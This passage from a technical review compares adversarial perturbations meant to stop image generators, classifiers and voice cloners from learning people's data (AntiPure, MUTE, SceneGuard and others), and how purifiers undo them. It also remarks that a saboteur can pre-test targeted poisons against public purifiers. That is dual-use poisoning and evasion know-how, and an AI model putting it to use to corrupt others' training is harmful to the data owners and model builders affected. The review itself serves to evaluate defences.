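- It works directly on pixels and has no encoder. Tools such as Mist succeed largely by disturbing the encoder of the generator that the trainer fine-tunes. When Yang and colleagues attacked a generator's denoising network without using the encoder's gradients, fine-tuning suffered much less.
- Its parameters are frozen. Perturbed pictures can gradually lead a generator astray during fine-tuning, but they can't change what a finished purifier has learned about clean pictures.
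- It starts from a low noise level. A diffusion model settles the coarse structure of a picture while the noise is strong and adds texture when the noise is weak. A purifier performs only the last part of this process, so an attack on it can change texture but can't turn a face into something else.

### AntiPure's gain and its limits

Yang and colleagues therefore designed AntiPure to make the purifier itself damage the picture, so that the generator learns the damage, instead of trying to get an ordinary protection through the purifier intact. Its objective is to raise the purifier's training loss, with two further terms added.

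The first term divides the purifier's estimate of the clean picture into small patches, splits each patch into waves, and strengthens the finest ones. This adds a faint regular grid, which the purifier controls less well than coarse structure. AntiPure's other term targets the time step, the input that indicates how much noise the picture contains. It favours perturbations that make the network predict nearly the same noise whether it receives the correct time step or a much higher one, so that the network is less able to apply the right denoising at each stage.

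The tests used photos of 100 people from two collections, with a perturbation budget equivalent to 8/255. The purifier was GrIDPure, which repeats short rounds of noising and denoising on overlapping parts of the picture. With the usual noise schedule, each pass adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the perturbation can change a single pixel value. After 40 passes, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth, a method for training a generator to reproduce one person's appearance, and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person.

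On one collection, the average similarity was 0.611 with AntiPure and 0.642 with Anti-DreamBooth, the best older tool in that test. On the other, it was 0.548 with AntiPure and 0.585 with the closest competitor. The improvement was small on both. The generated faces had speckles and patches of unnatural texture, but the person was still recognisable. Yang and colleagues argue that these flaws are enough for people to tell that the pictures are fake, and they support this with sample pictures.

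The number of purification passes also matters. The next table covers the first collection, where unprotected, unpurified photos gave a similarity of 0.694. The last two columns give a general measure of how far the generated pictures differ from real ones. Its value for unprotected photos was 37.

| Purification passes | Face similarity, Anti-DreamBooth | Face similarity, AntiPure | Distance from real pictures, Anti-DreamBooth | Distance from real pictures, AntiPure |
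|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.636 | 125 | 54 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.627 | 85 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.647 | 0.608 | 81 | 69 |
| 40 | 0.639 | 0.599 | 77 | 78 |

AntiPure's effect grows as the trainer purifies more, which fits its aim of making the purifier damage the picture. A trainer who stopped after ten passes would see much less damage from AntiPure than from Anti-DreamBooth. The experiment did not include purified photos that were never protected, so some of the damage at 40 passes may come from purification itself. The comparison between the two tools is fair, but the difference from 0.694 may overstate how much protection is left.

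AntiPure's changes were also less visible than those of the older tools in three of four comparisons using a perceptual measure. Rotating the protected pictures hardly weakened the effect, and cropping and enlarging them strengthened it.

All these tests come from AntiPure's developers, who assumed that the protector has access to the purifier. GrIDPure dates from 2024, and the tests leave out noisy upscaling, BridgePure and general image editors. Stronger noise might disrupt a fine regular grid. If AntiPure were public, BridgePure could also learn to reverse its changes from pairs of images before and after protection.

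### Attempts that failed, and perturbations fitted to one network

Pleimling and colleagues, who cleaned protected pictures with general image editors, included their own denoiser in the optimisation of two protections, but it still removed the resulting perturbations easily. This is somewhat surprising because the open models in that study have an encoder, and AntiPure's task is harder without one. Even if an encoder is easy to disturb, the perturbation may not survive when the model then adds noise to the encoded picture.

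The result was similar for speech. Fan and colleagues computed voice protections to survive their own cleaner, but most clones still passed verification after cleaning.

Neither failure rules out a resistant perturbation. Both teams were testing their own cleaner, so they had less reason than someone protecting data to keep searching for a perturbation that would defeat it. The AntiPure tests have the opposite bias, because AntiPure's developers chose the purifier and its settings.

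A perturbation optimised against one network may work less well against others. Wang and colleagues computed unlearnable examples using one set of pretrained classifier weights. A model trained from those same weights reached only about 28% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 45% or more when training started from other pretrained weights. A perturbation optimised through one purifier could likewise lose strength when the trainer uses another.

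### Low frequencies, colour and natural-looking texture

A perturber can also exploit a denoiser's tendency to keep natural-looking patterns, without computing gradients through the denoiser. Pleimling and colleagues recommend low frequencies as promising for future protections because the VINE watermark, which uses them, resisted denoising. But VINE is vulnerable to slight cropping, so relying on one property is risky.

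Smooth colour perturbations have a similar weakness, since ECLIPSE overcame coloured patches by adding greyscale conversion and light noise to diffusion. A trainer can combine operations that remove different kinds of perturbation, so a perturbation has to withstand the whole combination.

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* describes perturbations that resemble natural texture in the early layers of a classifier. Wang and colleagues wanted unlearnable examples that still work when the trainer starts from a pretrained network and freezes its first layers. Those layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, whereas older perturbations have relatively more of their energy in medium and high frequencies. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers, the responses to clean and perturbed pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two stages, so hardly any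 of the perturbation reached the layers still being trained.

Their method compares channels, the maps in which a layer records where it has detected a certain pattern. A Gram matrix lists how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places, which describes texture without fixing its position. While training a stand-in classifier on perturbed pictures, the perturber adds the penalty

$$R=\big\|\mathrm{Gram}(h(x+\delta))-\mathrm{Gram}(h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))\big\|_F^2$$

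where h is the stand-in's early layers and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is those of a frozen pretrained network. The perturber then adjusts δ to lower the stand-in's classification loss, as Huang and colleagues did. The penalty changes the stand-in rather than δ directly, so δ has to work on a network whose early layers treat texture much as pretrained layers do.

On a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with its first layers frozen, the new perturbations held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 46.88% for the best older method. Accuracy was 24.39% versus 40.66% on CIFAR-100, and 31.56% versus 49.35% on a 200-class set of small ImageNet pictures. The perturbations also worked on networks with other designs. They became weaker when Wang and colleagues trained the early layers to pick out class-related content. In the hardest of these tests, CIFAR-10 accuracy reached 55.29%, compared with at least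 66.78% for the older methods.

This is good evidence of robustness to frozen layers, though it comes from the method's developers. The tests did not include a purifier, JPEG compression or greyscale conversion. Texture that a classifier's first layers treat as natural might also survive a denoiser, since both have learned from ordinary pictures, but a denoiser responds to individual pixels as well as texture statistics. The perturbations had the usual budget of 8/255 and the tests measured only accuracy, so the perturbations may be more or less visible than older ones of the same size.

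### Hiding in the loud parts of speech

Many audio protections put their changes in quiet parts of the spectrum, where listeners won't notice them but denoisers are likely to remove them. *MUTE* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts them in loud parts instead. It protects voice recordings from software that animates a portrait to match speech, by trying to spoil the match between lips and sound. It does not target model training, but its way of placing the perturbation could apply there too.

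MUTE computes the short-time Fourier transform of the perturbation δ, weakens the entries where the original speech is quiet, and converts the result back to a waveform. It then penalises the difference:

$$L_{\mathrm{STFT}}=\big\|\delta-\mathrm{ISTFT}(M\odot\mathrm{STFT}(\delta))\big\|_2^2$$

The mask M is 1 where the speech is strong, which here means everywhere except the quietest quarter of the spectrogram and frequencies outside 80 to 7,600 Hz, and smaller elsewhere. ISTFT converts the spectrogram back to audio, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The rest of the objective disturbs how the video model links sound to the face and changes the model's internal description of the speech at each moment.

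The table shows how well lips and sound matched after each cleaning method. Higher scores are better. The last column, calculated from these scores, gives the share of the lost match that cleaning restored.

| Cleaning | Lip-match score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | – |
| Demucs, a network that separates sound sources | 1.53 | 5% |
| Filtering by frequency | 2.25 | 21% |
| Halving the sampling rate and restoring it | 2.91 | 37% |
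| WavePurifier, a diffusion purifier | 3.49 | 50% |
| Cleaning optimised against the protection | 4.27 | 68% |
| Unprotected speech | 5.66 | – |

After every kind of cleaning, MUTE kept more of its effect than the best older perturbation, scoring at least 0.4 points lower (lower scores mean a stronger effect). The diffusion purifier, WavePurifier, still undid half of MUTE's effect. WavePurifier is not the strongest cleaner available, since AudioPure did better in Fan and colleagues' tests on voice cloning.

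Kim and colleagues gave the optimised cleaner access to the original, unprotected recording. Someone who had that recording would not need to clean the protected one, so the 68% is weak evidence of what an ordinary trainer could recover.

Placing the perturbation in loud regions seems to account for only a small part of MUTE's robustness. Without the STFT penalty, the score was 1.49 before cleaning and 3.18 after halving and restoring the sampling rate. With the penalty, the scores were 1.33 and 2.91. The penalty made the perturbation slightly stronger both before and after cleaning, but cleaning raised the score by about the same amount with or without it.

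The protected speech also sounded worse, scoring 2.52 on a standard quality scale compared with 4.5 for the original, and a speech recogniser got 11.7% of the words wrong. Halving the perturbation budget raised the quality score to 2.95 but weakened the protection, with a lip-match score of 1.90. A perturbation has to be fairly strong to hide among loud sounds. Silence-the-Mimic reduces one kind of exposure with less loss of quality by leaving phase unchanged, although it was tested on fewer kinds of cleaning.

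### Audible background noise

If surviving requires a stronger perturbation, a speaker could stop trying to hide it. Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, mix speech with recordings of places such as airports, streets and parks. They reason that listeners accept ordinary background sound and that a denoiser can't easily separate it from the speech. The protected recording is

$$x'(t)=x(t)+\gamma\,m(t)\,n(t)$$

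where n is the background recording, m(t) varies between 0 and 1 to control when the noise is heard, and γ sets its overall strength. In 50 gradient steps, the tool adjusts m and γ to make a speaker encoder's embedding of the result less like that of the original. The noise stays between 10 and 20 decibels below the speech.

Average similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.945, compared with 0.968 for Gaussian noise in the same range of loudness and 0.972 for background noise without optimisation. Sang and Liu stress that the drop is extremely statistically significant, but their baseline is each original recording compared with itself, which gives exactly 1, so almost any change would reliably lower it. Kim and colleagues use the same type of encoder and count two recordings as the same speaker when their similarity is above 0.25, so the voice is still easily recognisable at 0.945.

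The study describes the threat as training a speech synthesiser on protected recordings, but its main test measured the change in embeddings instead of training one. A separate test gave protected reference clips to an existing voice cloner, and the share of clones that passed a similarity threshold fell from 20.0% to 13.3%.

The apparent robustness to cleaning is hard to interpret. Average similarity in this test was 0.937 before cleaning. MP3 compression lowered it to about 0.90, a simple noise-removal method lowered it to 0.745, and halving the sampling rate lowered it to 0.688. Sang and Liu conclude that cleaning can strengthen the protection. But halving the sampling rate removes high frequencies from any voice, so it would also lower the similarity for unprotected speech. Without unprotected recordings cleaned the same way, the experiment can't separate that damage from the effect of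 the background noise.

The cleaning methods tested also did not include a neural denoiser, which a trainer would probably try first on speech with traffic in the background, since developers train speech denoisers on this kind of mixture. The adversarial perturbations in Chen and colleagues' experiments got past such a denoiser, apparently because they didn't sound like noise. SceneGuard lacks that advantage because its perturbations do sound like noise. Sang and Liu acknowledge that software designed to separate speech from a known type of scene might defeat it.

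The protected speech stayed easy to understand, with 3.6% of words misrecognised, but its quality score was only 2.03. The low quality might matter less for a podcast recorded outdoors than for a singer's studio recording.

### The last move and the cost of making it

Pleimling and colleagues argue that a protector has "only one chance", because once someone has removed the protection from a published picture, its owner can't secure it again. Yang and colleagues set a more modest goal, saying that protection can still "raise the costs of customization". Both can be right, because a perturbation that will fail against next year's cleaner may still discourage people this year if getting round it takes enough work.

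The extra work seems small for someone imitating one artist or person. Noisy upscaling, for example, takes about an hour of computing. An imitator who purified photos protected with AntiPure and got speckled faces would notice and could try fewer passes or a different cleaner.

Even a perturbation that survives cleaning for only a short time can help a saboteur, since one successful training run may be enough. The saboteur can test a poison against public purifiers before releasing it. The trainer acts after the release but gains little from this, because a targeted poison barely shows in validation.

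The argument about the burden of cleaning is most convincing for companies that collect data on a large scale, because diffusion purification of a large collection takes a lot of computing time and can lower accuracy on unperturbed images. If only a few files are protected, a company might prefer to leave them out, which is what many owners want. To do so, it has to identify them. A detector such as LightShed can do that, but it also lets the company clean only those files, which removes most of the burden.
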